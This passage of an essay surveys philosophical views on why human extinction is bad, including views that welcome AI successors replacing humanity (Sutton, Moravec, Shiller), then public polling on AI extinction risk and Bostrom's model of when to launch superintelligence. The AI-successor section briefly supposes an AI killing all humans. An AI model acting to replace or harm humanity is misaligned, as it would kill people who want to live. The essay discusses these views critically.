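Contractualism limits the sacrifices that preventing extinction could justify, because contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time. On a version that looks at people's prospects in advance, if the government rejects a policy that would lower everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand, each of us can complain about losing that much safety. That complaint outweighs a small tax but not the loss of a pension, and adding ten quadrillion possible descendants doesn't change this.

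The argument depends on the premise that possible people have no complaints, and a critic can say that this premise doesn't follow from contractualism. If a good life benefits the person who has it, perhaps a possible person could object to a principle under which they never get one. Finneron-Burns can answer that there is no such person. That is a natural answer, but it implies that a generation could end humanity just to avoid the noise of children without doing anything wrong. She could soften this by saying that her theory covers only what people owe each other, so the end of humanity might be a great pity even if causing it isn't wrong.

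### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Johann Frick agrees that we don't wrong people by failing to create them, but he thinks we have a reason to keep humanity going. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he favours basing that reason on humanity's "final value" rather than on maximising the number of happy lives. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures are, and the right response to such a thing is to want it to last. If you value a language, for example, you want people to go on speaking it, but you needn't want as many speakers as possible.

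On this view, the childless world has lost something, and extinction is different in kind from near-extinction, because humanity would survive a war that killed 99% of people. But Frick says the reason to preserve humanity would presumably no longer apply, or would be outweighed, if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against that qualification. The argument starts with two possible futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and another in which every life is barely not worth living. Fanciullo turns the first into the second by changing one life at a time, and compares each step with extinction. If only welfare matters, survival is better than extinction as long as the good in people's lives outweighs the bad. If humanity has extra value, survival should sometimes be better even when the bad outweighs the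 good.

Suppose there will be a million more people, each with a life worth plus one or minus one, and that humanity's survival is worth 1,000. Then a future with 500,400 slightly bad lives and 499,600 slightly good ones is better than extinction, even though the total welfare of those lives is −800. Fanciullo finds this implausible. Frick could say that humanity's value counts only when total welfare is positive, but then a tiny improvement to one life would add the whole 1,000 if it made the total positive, which looks arbitrary.

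One response is to say that humanity's value shrinks gradually as people's lives get worse, and disappears when those lives are no longer worth living. This fits Frick's remark that he wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". But it ties humanity's value so closely to people's welfare that it is less clear what humanity's value adds beyond welfare.

It is also unclear what "humanity" is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that most people, when pressed, mean more than just the humans now living. They seem to have in mind something like a corporate body that exists apart from its members. That helps explain why people might mourn humanity even when no individual has lost anything, but such a body is an odd thing to make sacrifices for.

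Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, had made a much stricter demand in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that our first duty is to ensure that people continue to exist. Earlier ethics, he argued, dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because people couldn't do much to anyone else. Now that technology lets us ruin the conditions for human life, we need an ethics that covers the distant future. Humans are also, as far as we know, the only creatures that can take responsibility for what they do, so if we disappeared, responsibility and any moral life in the physical world would disappear too. Jonas thought we owe this duty to the idea of humanity rather than to the unborn, since nobody has a right to be born.

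Jonas draws practical conclusions that Frick doesn't. He argues that when a technology might bring great benefits or destroy us, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than the good one. He thinks people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, least of all to make life better for those who are already doing well. This could require people alive today to give up very large benefits.

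Jonas's argument is weakest in its step from responsibility to a duty to preserve it. We should keep our promises, but that doesn't oblige us to make sure there are always promises to keep. Jonas tries to justify this step with a metaphysical claim, that it is better for beings with purposes to exist than not to, and readers who doubt the claim have little reason to accept the duty. His rule against gambling with humanity's existence is also hard to follow literally. Banning a technology may leave us less able to stop an asteroid or a plague, so every choice risks humanity's existence to some extent, and we still need to compare the odds.

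### What the living need from the future

Samuel Scheffler (2024), in a lecture from 2012, asks how we would react if we knew that humanity was about to end. He first imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that many of your projects would seem less important to you. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to go on.

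You would also be horrified because everyone you love would die. To set that reason aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years but no one need die early. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be full of "apathy, anomie, and despair", that its institutions would decay, and that people would become less convinced that much of what they did had a point. He concludes that for many things to matter to us now, we need other people to live after us, including people we will never know.

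In a later book, which Greaves reviewed, he gives four reasons to care about future generations. First, we have an interest in their survival, because much of what we do gets its value from being part of a longer history. Second, many of us love humanity. Third, we value things like singing, friendship and jokes, and valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Fourth, we and later people depend on each other, since they need us to leave them a habitable world and we need them to give our lives their point.

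Greaves thinks that much of Scheffler's account describes our concern for future generations without justifying it. If someone asks why they should worry about future generations, the answer that they love humanity only raises the question of why they should love it. She finds the appeal to interest worse if it means self-interest, because I would then be protecting the happiness of quadrillions of people in order to feel better about my own everyday life. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that future people matter to us in their own right. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing new, since either we simply do value future people or they matter whether we value them or not, as utilitarians already say.

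Greaves also doubts that needing posterity so much is healthy, and suggests that mindfulness might teach us to value the present. The despair in the novel might also fade if people found other projects worth doing in the time left.

Scheffler's argument is harder to defend if people freely choose to be the last generation than if they are infertile. People who had all made that choice would presumably not despair about it. Scheffler would still have a reason to object, because the singing and the jokes would end, but he could no longer cite people's despair, his most striking evidence.

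His reasons also don't get much stronger as the possible future gets longer. We know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, yet cancer researchers keep working. If a few more centuries of human life are enough to give our projects their point, his argument supports protecting those centuries but gives little reason to protect the millions of years after them, which longtermists think hold nearly all the value.

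### The dead and the unborn

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that ending humanity would wrong the dead, even if everyone alive agreed to it and there seemed to be nobody else to wrong. Our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and ending posterity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, also by Kaczmarek and Beard, sets out the principle behind this argument. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty required, because they reasonably judge that it will let others achieve a greater good. If those others then fail to promote that good, they wrong the person who made the sacrifice.

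Suppose a woman ruins her health draining a marsh so that the valley will be safe to farm. Her neighbours would wrong her if they let it flood again out of laziness. It is less clear that they would wrong her if they and their descendants farmed it for three hundred years and then peacefully died out. Finneron-Burns makes a related criticism in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She argues that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. The families who farmed the valley have already had the benefit. We can say that the woman's sacrifice is unfinished until more people are born only if we think those people would benefit from existing. Finneron-Burns says that Kaczmarek and Beard assume this without enough support.

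If the argument works, it makes extinction worse than near-extinction, but the difference does not grow with the length of the future that would be lost. The same is true of Ord's duty to pass on our inheritance.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, thinks we can wrong people before they exist, much as we can wrong them after they die. Suppose we know that climate change will badly affect people two thousand years from now, but we spend money on trivial comforts instead of preventing it, and a century later another generation solves the problem. According to Floris, we still wronged those future people because we ignored their claims when we decided. They already count as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

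Floris argues that the rights of expected persons are weaker than ours. In his view, we care about expected persons only because we care about persons, so being a person is the source of the value and matters more. If money for protecting the future could instead save living people from long-term hunger, and their interest is as weighty as the future interest at stake, the hungry come first. If the money would only buy us comforts, the future comes first. He concludes that protecting the future can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key priority.

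That may underestimate the numbers. Suppose an expected person's claim counts for a tenth of a living person's. If there will be 100 trillion future people, their claims together count for as much as those of ten trillion living people. So giving future people a lower status isn't enough to avoid strong longtermism. Floris also needs to deny, as many defenders of rights do, that weaker claims can add up and outweigh stronger ones.

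Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that other attempts to discount the future don't go far enough. We may owe more to friends and relatives than to strangers, but we still owe strangers a great deal, and if we could help a quadrillion of them, that would seem more urgent than almost anything. So he looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. One is that we can't genuinely appreciate what will be good in their lives. In a million years people might enjoy concerts in which performers move magnets around the audience. He argues that organising our lives around goods like that would be inauthentic, like teaching Zen for years while privately finding meditation tedious. He also thinks that helping far-future people adds less meaning to our own lives. A natural reply is that you needn't appreciate someone's music to care whether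 they live. Riedener himself says that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

Neither theory settles the case of the childless world, and Floris gives no verdict on it. On his account, billions of future people have claims on us because they are very likely to exist. If everyone decides not to have children, those people are no longer likely to exist, and their claims seem to disappear. Someone would have to explain whether a generation can escape its duties that way. A right to clean air if you exist is also different from a right to exist.

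### People who think extinction would be better

The South African philosopher David Benatar denies that the childless world has lost anything. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that their absences aren't symmetrical. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Existing therefore brings both good and bad, while never existing avoids the pain, which is good, and lacks the pleasure, which isn't bad. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

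Part of his evidence is how we react to other places. We are sad for people in a distant country whose lives are full of suffering, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The standard objection is that Benatar judges the two absences by different standards. If a lack of pain can be good when nobody exists, a lack of pleasure should be able to be bad. If each matters only when someone exists, neither matters on the empty island. Benatar replies that his asymmetry best explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about making happy people can explain the same judgements without calling an empty island good, but they then have to say why a child's suffering would count against creating it when its happiness wouldn't count in favour. Benatar's argument also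 implies that a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than no life. He accepts this, and argues separately that real lives are far worse than we like to think.

He distinguishes dying out from being killed off, and thinks only the first could be acceptable. He even considers allowing a few births so that the last generation doesn't suffer alone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose reasons are environmental, also wants people to stop having children and rejects any method that would cut lives short. A tiny group called the Gaia Liberation Front has called for engineered plagues, but that is rare even among people who want humanity to end.

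Suffering-focused views lead to similar conclusions from a simpler premise, that reducing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. On the most extreme of these views, no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks an empty world would be the best possible one, though he wouldn't call it good. The most famous objection, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that if only suffering counted, a ruler who could destroy everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it.

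People with these views can avoid that conclusion by adding a right not to be killed, or by giving happiness some weight. They also have practical reasons not to want human extinction, which would end factory farming but leave wild animals suffering with nobody to help them. Many therefore try to prevent futures with enormous suffering, which is a different aim from keeping humanity alive and sometimes competes with it for money.

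According to *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis, Adam Kirsch suggests in his book on radical environmentalists and transhumanists that advocates of extinction may be more willing than the rest of us to face the fact that humanity won't last. This fact is a weak reason to welcome extinction. Everyone dies eventually, and we don't usually conclude from this that dying young does no harm.

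### People who would welcome AI successors

Some people would accept the end of humanity if AI took our place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, announced a 2023 talk by saying that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1990s that intelligent machines would be our "mind children", and that we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, "we should engineer our extinction" so that they could have the planet's resources.

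Sutton is talking mainly about who will be in charge, and people could go on living in a world run by AI, whereas Shiller is talking about humans no longer existing. It's unclear how common either view is. The evidence is mostly public statements and second-hand stories, which show that some prominent people hold such views but not whether one AI researcher in a hundred agrees or one in ten.

Shiller's argument is awkward for longtermists because it assumes little beyond the total view. If machines could have far more well-being than we do, replacing us would be an improvement unless the transition went very badly. The usual definitions don't rule out such a replacement either. Bostrom's covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, and Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On those definitions, an AI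 that killed all of us might not have caused human extinction. People who agree that we must prevent extinction may therefore disagree about what counts as extinction.

The most serious objection is that the machines might feel nothing, in which case we would have given up everything for a world with nobody in it. Even if they were conscious, Frick could say that something irreplaceable had been lost, as when a better painting replaces one you love. For Scheffler, whether the replacement was bad might depend on whether the machines kept up our traditions. None of this would justify killing eight billion people who would rather live.

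### Where the accounts agree

Several of the answers below follow from a view's premises, because its defenders didn't discuss near-extinction or set a limit on sacrifice.

| View | Is a freely chosen, painless extinction bad? | Is extinction much worse than near-extinction? | How much sacrifice could it justify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, if future lives would be good | Yes, if survivors would recover | Almost any amount, if the future is long enough |
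| Finneron-Burns | Not wrong | No, apart from the extra deaths and distress | What the risk to each living person justifies |
| Frick | Yes | Yes, by an unspecified amount | Some, but no more for a larger population |
| Scheffler | Yes | Yes, because survivors can carry on what we value | Some, mostly for the nearer future |
| Jonas | Yes, it breaches the first duty | Yes | Large benefits that put humanity at risk |
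| Kaczmarek and Beard | Yes, it wrongs the dead | Yes | Limited by what we owe them |
| Floris | No verdict | Unclear | Less important interests of the living |
| Benatar | No, it is better than continuing | No | None to keep humanity going |
| Suffering-focused views | Often no | Depends on the suffering that follows | Whatever prevents the most suffering |
| Replacement by AI | Not if the successors are good enough | Depends on the successors | Little, if it delays them |

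Nearly all of these philosophers, including Benatar, would want to stop a nuclear war or a plague that killed everyone, because it would kill people who wanted to live. That agreement is enough to support doing more about violent catastrophes without first deciding whose theory is right. They disagree about measures that protect humanity's future but not people alive now. For example, Frick and Jonas have a reason to fund a refuge for a few thousand survivors, while Finneron-Burns has almost none.

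Even people who think extinction involves a further loss may not think that loss is large enough to put prevention ahead of other causes. The $1 billion programme that lowers the risk by one in a million would match bednets only if humanity's survival were worth 242 billion lives beyond our own, about thirty times the number of people alive. Neither Frick nor Scheffler gives a figure, and it is hard to see how a love of humanity or a debt to the dead could be worth that much. If the same money lowered the risk by one in 100,000, the figure would fall to 17 billion, which someone who loved humanity might accept.

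## What the public thinks about extinction

Nanda and Alexander assume that their listeners already think extinction would be terrible. Psychologists have only recently started to test this assumption. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States on how bad human extinction would be. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, and also asked how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they would give to preventing it.

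### How many people think extinction is bad

In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad when the only other answer was "not bad". Coleman and colleagues also let people answer "neither good nor bad", and about a quarter of Americans did so. Asked about extinction within the next hundred years, 69% of Americans called it bad in 2022 and 66% in 2024, while about 7% called it good. Among Chinese respondents, 70% called it bad and 9% called it good.

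These majorities are large, but both sides of the dispute usually talk as if nearly everyone agreed. About one American in three wouldn't say the end of humanity within a century would be bad. Perhaps some share Benatar's view, and others think extinction can't matter once nobody is left to mind. They are less likely to have imagined a gentle end, because most participants in the 2024 survey said they had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering.

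Coleman and colleagues gave people a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The most popular were that it would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. The first two go beyond the deaths, and on average people thought that even a painless extinction would be bad. So most people don't seem to hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens. But ticking a reason on a list doesn't show how much weight someone gives it against billions of deaths.

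### Parfit's question

To test Parfit's prediction that most people wouldn't find extinction uniquely bad, Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They then asked which difference in badness was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

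Only participants who had ranked no catastrophe as the best of three outcomes and extinction as the worst were asked the main question. In the version with no extra prompt, this excluded 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans in a later study and 34% of a group of Oxford students. Among everyone who saw the unprompted British version, 19% said they found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of those who answered the main question.

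The researchers replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. This also makes it easier to agree with him. The step from 80% dead to everyone dead kills 1.6 billion people, instead of the 80 million in Parfit's version, so a smaller loss beyond the deaths is enough to make it worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. If the researchers had kept 99%, even fewer people would probably have agreed with Parfit.

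Different participants saw different versions of the three outcomes. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
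| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think so few people find extinction uniquely bad without a prompt for two reasons. One is that people feel strongly for the victims, which makes killing 80% of people seem nearly as bad as killing everyone. They expected this feeling to be weaker when the victims were zebras, or when a catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. More people did find extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the American result for sterilisation could have been due to chance. Sterilisation isn't quite the childless world that philosophers discuss, because losing the ability to have children against your will is itself a serious harm.

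The other reason is that people don't think about the future unless someone mentions it. In the reminder version, participants read that humanity could still have a long future if most people died, because the survivors might recover, but would have none if everyone died. These few sentences doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. That is encouraging for people like MacAskill who want to explain the ethics, since the explanation can be short.

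But the reminder wasn't neutral. Participants read nothing comparable about the dead, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference.

The promise of a very good future had the largest effect. Participants read that humanity would live for a very long time without wars, crime or depression, including after recovering from the smaller catastrophe. Few people expect this. Americans in the first study expected, on average, a future only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse. The text promising a very good future also guaranteed that the survivors would recover, whereas the reminder said only that they might. It also added that extinction would destroy all human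 knowledge and culture. Any of these changes could have persuaded people, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the quality of the future.

Schubert and colleagues don't think the unprompted answers reflect people's considered views. They point out that people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The relationship was weaker in the American sample, though, and most Oxford students didn't find extinction uniquely bad without a prompt.

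The group that agreed most with Parfit was 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Only 28 of them answered the main question without a prompt, and 24 of those found extinction uniquely bad. This judgement may have led them to the cause, but many had probably also read Parfit's argument after joining. Either way, people who campaign against existential risk shouldn't assume their audience shares their view of what makes extinction so bad.

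### What kind of future people want

Most people don't seem to accept the total view, which is one possible reason to find extinction uniquely bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a humanity of one million people at a time that lasts 300,000 years with a humanity of one billion at a time that lasts 300 years. People preferred the longer future, although someone who holds the total view should be indifferent, because the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both.

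This preference is closer to Frick's idea that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. The researchers suspected that, as Scheffler argues, people find more meaning in their own lives when they know humanity will continue for a long time, and they planned a second study to test this. If they are right, many people could accept a moral argument for preventing extinction without accepting Bostrom's ten quadrillion future lives as a reason.

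### How likely people think extinction is

The median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 5%. The median Chinese participant put the chance this century at 15%, although the difference could be due to chance. The American figure is close to the median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. About three-quarters of participants in both countries estimated at least 1%, which is Nanda's threshold for AI alone.

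People give very different estimates when researchers ask in other ways. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several online studies by Spencer Greenberg in 2017, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next fifty years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. Coleman and colleagues mention an older study in which only 3% of people expected extinction within a hundred years. So it would be risky to base a budget on the 5% figure, and its similarity to the experts' figure may be a coincidence.

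People are much more pessimistic when asked about other kinds of ending. Randle, in *Many fear the worst for humanity*, reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, in which 54% put the risk of "our way of life ending" within a century at 50% or more, though that could happen without anybody dying.

The same ambiguity affects a result that Billet, White and colleagues reported in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans and found that about a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of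 civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which each participant read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Participants said whether they would support extreme action against that risk, such as imposing martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget. People who thought the end of the world was near were more willing to support such measures, while those who expected God or another supernatural force to cause it were less willing.

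Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause, and they also tended to see the end of the world more positively. Telling them that everyone could die soon might not have the effect Alexander expects, since some already believe it and don't think people should try to stop it. But people who saw the end as good were more willing to support extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. The survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

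### Polls about AI

Recent polls have mostly been about AI, and their results vary just as much. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. Two months later, in a poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely.

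Both results can be right, because someone may think AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity and still think three other causes are more likely. People also say "somewhat likely" rather easily. When YouGov asked about nine threats in 2023, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

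The numbers were higher in an online poll of Americans that Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, after two Anthropic employees publicly put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 10%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the main result. A Chinese-language article from the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) gave the breakdown: 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a high or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk, and 7% saw none.

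Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This doesn't show how likely they thought the threat was. People can be very concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening, especially if it would kill everyone they know, and someone who agrees with Benatar can think extinction is quite likely without being concerned. The 73% figure is therefore better evidence that people would listen to a warning than that they believe the risk is large.

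In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If this divergence continues, advocates may find it harder to treat the danger from AI as common ground, even if both sides still think extinction would be bad.

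### Wanting more done

In Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey of Americans, 92% said that humanity could lower the risk of extinction at least slightly. Participants in a later survey thought governments could do the most and ordinary citizens the least.

The 2022 survey also asked what share of the world's income goes towards reducing extinction risk and what share should. The median guess was 2%, at least 2,000 times Ord's estimate of actual spending. The median recommendation was 11%, eleven times his long-term target. This suggests that most people would support spending more than the world spends now, but participants didn't have to say where the money would come from, so the 11% is a poor guide to how much more.

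In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% agreed with the same statement. People can agree with the statement without thinking that AI should take priority over pandemics or schools.

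### Putting extinction first

In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours guessed that most people would agree that avoiding human extinction should be a top priority. Coleman and colleagues found some support for this in a survey of 185 Americans, 63% of whom agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

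The answer changed when people had to compare extinction with other problems. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, and preventing extinction came sixth on average. It ranked behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. But people disagreed widely about where it belonged. Their rankings of extinction were more spread out than random rankings would have been, which suggests that many put it at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

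Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, this threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk. Of the same 185 Americans, 63% had said that extinction *should* be the very highest priority, so at least a third of them must have said both that it should come first and that it wasn't likely enough to come first.

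A threshold of 30% is very high even if we count only people alive today. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or about four million a year over a century. People may still reasonably put healthcare first if they doubt governments could lower the risk much, or think we owe more to people who are already suffering. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine either possibility closely.

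In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers asked half of the participants to consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. These participants said how likely that risk would have to be to become the very highest priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The researchers hoped the comparison would make people notice how much worse extinction would be. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group, compared with 20% in the group that hadn't considered the city.

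Everyone then chose how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, such as healthcare and homelessness. The scale ran from −3, for strongly favouring the other issue, to +3, for strongly favouring extinction prevention. The group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't mainly base their priorities on their stated thresholds.

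The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate of the risk fell from 75% to 63% when they considered the city, so only about one person in eight had a new reason to put extinction first. If each of those people had moved a whole point up the scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12, which is close to the difference the researchers found and too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

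In their other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value. They learned to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption, and then had to use the method when answering questions about extinction. The lesson had almost no effect on their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their estimates of the risk to a median of 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken it. As a result, 77% of those who took the lesson set a threshold above their own estimate, compared with 61% of those who didn't.

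People may still be open to argument. The lesson taught them to multiply, but left them to decide how bad extinction would be and whether to count future generations. Schubert and colleagues' reminder did address the future, and it changed many people's answers about how bad extinction would be. But the researchers didn't ask whether people who read the reminder would also take money from healthcare to prevent extinction.

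Priorities may also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In the first experiment, participants who hadn't considered the city leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (average 0.54). In the second, those who hadn't taken the lesson leaned towards the other issues (average −0.68). The gap is too large to be chance. This may be because all participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened.

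Voters may not prioritize extinction unless a researcher prompts them to think about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name it. It's a little unfair to say these voters "don't care", as the headline does, because someone worried about rent and medical bills has already used both choices. But other polls also suggest that people worry more about other effects of technology than about extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

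### Giving something up

The poll questions that come closest to being about sacrifice are those on slowing AI down. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

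Support for a complete pause depends on the question. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. In the Politico poll a year later, 48% supported a pause and 31% wanted development to continue because of AI's benefits.

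For many people, slower AI may not be a sacrifice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so they might want to slow it down even if there were no risk of extinction. Support was much lower in the Politico poll, which mentioned a drawback. In that poll, 43% said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in order to make AI safer, while 37% preferred to accept the risk to stay ahead. But falling behind is a loss to the country rather than to anyone in particular, and people might answer differently if slowing AI meant going without a treatment that they or their children needed.

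## Whether to risk extinction for benefits to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could cure those diseases, every day of delay would mean more deaths. Someone who cares only about people now alive has to weigh those deaths against the chance that the same AI kills everyone.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) weighs the risk of extinction against the benefits to people now alive and finds that even a high risk is often worth taking. This shocked some of Bostrom's admirers, because his earlier work is a main source of the longtermist case for caution. MacAskill had predicted in 2022 that supporters who weren't longtermists might come to want to speed up AI. Bostrom's paper explains how they could reach that view while agreeing that extinction would be terrible and that the risk is large.

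### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks that in deciding whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), we are like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because all of us will die within decades if nothing changes. Others compare building it to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom objects that a roulette player can put the gun down and go on living. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

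His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Launching raises the average person's life expectancy if

**risk of extinction < 1 − (years expected without it ÷ years expected if it goes well)**

He assumes the average living person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Forty years is a little under 3% of 1,400, so launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%.

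Much smaller benefits would still justify large risks. If AI added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and if it also made life twice as good, 67%. But the calculation treats every year as equally valuable. It therefore implies that you should accept a 90% chance of immediate death for a 10% chance of 1,400 years, because that averages 140 years and you now expect 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and one of his later models allows for this reluctance.

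### Choosing when to launch

In practice we can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. It also lowers the average person's chance of being saved by about two points, since 2.5% of people die before a launch that had an 80% chance of saving them. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

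Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it improves very slowly, people die waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer.

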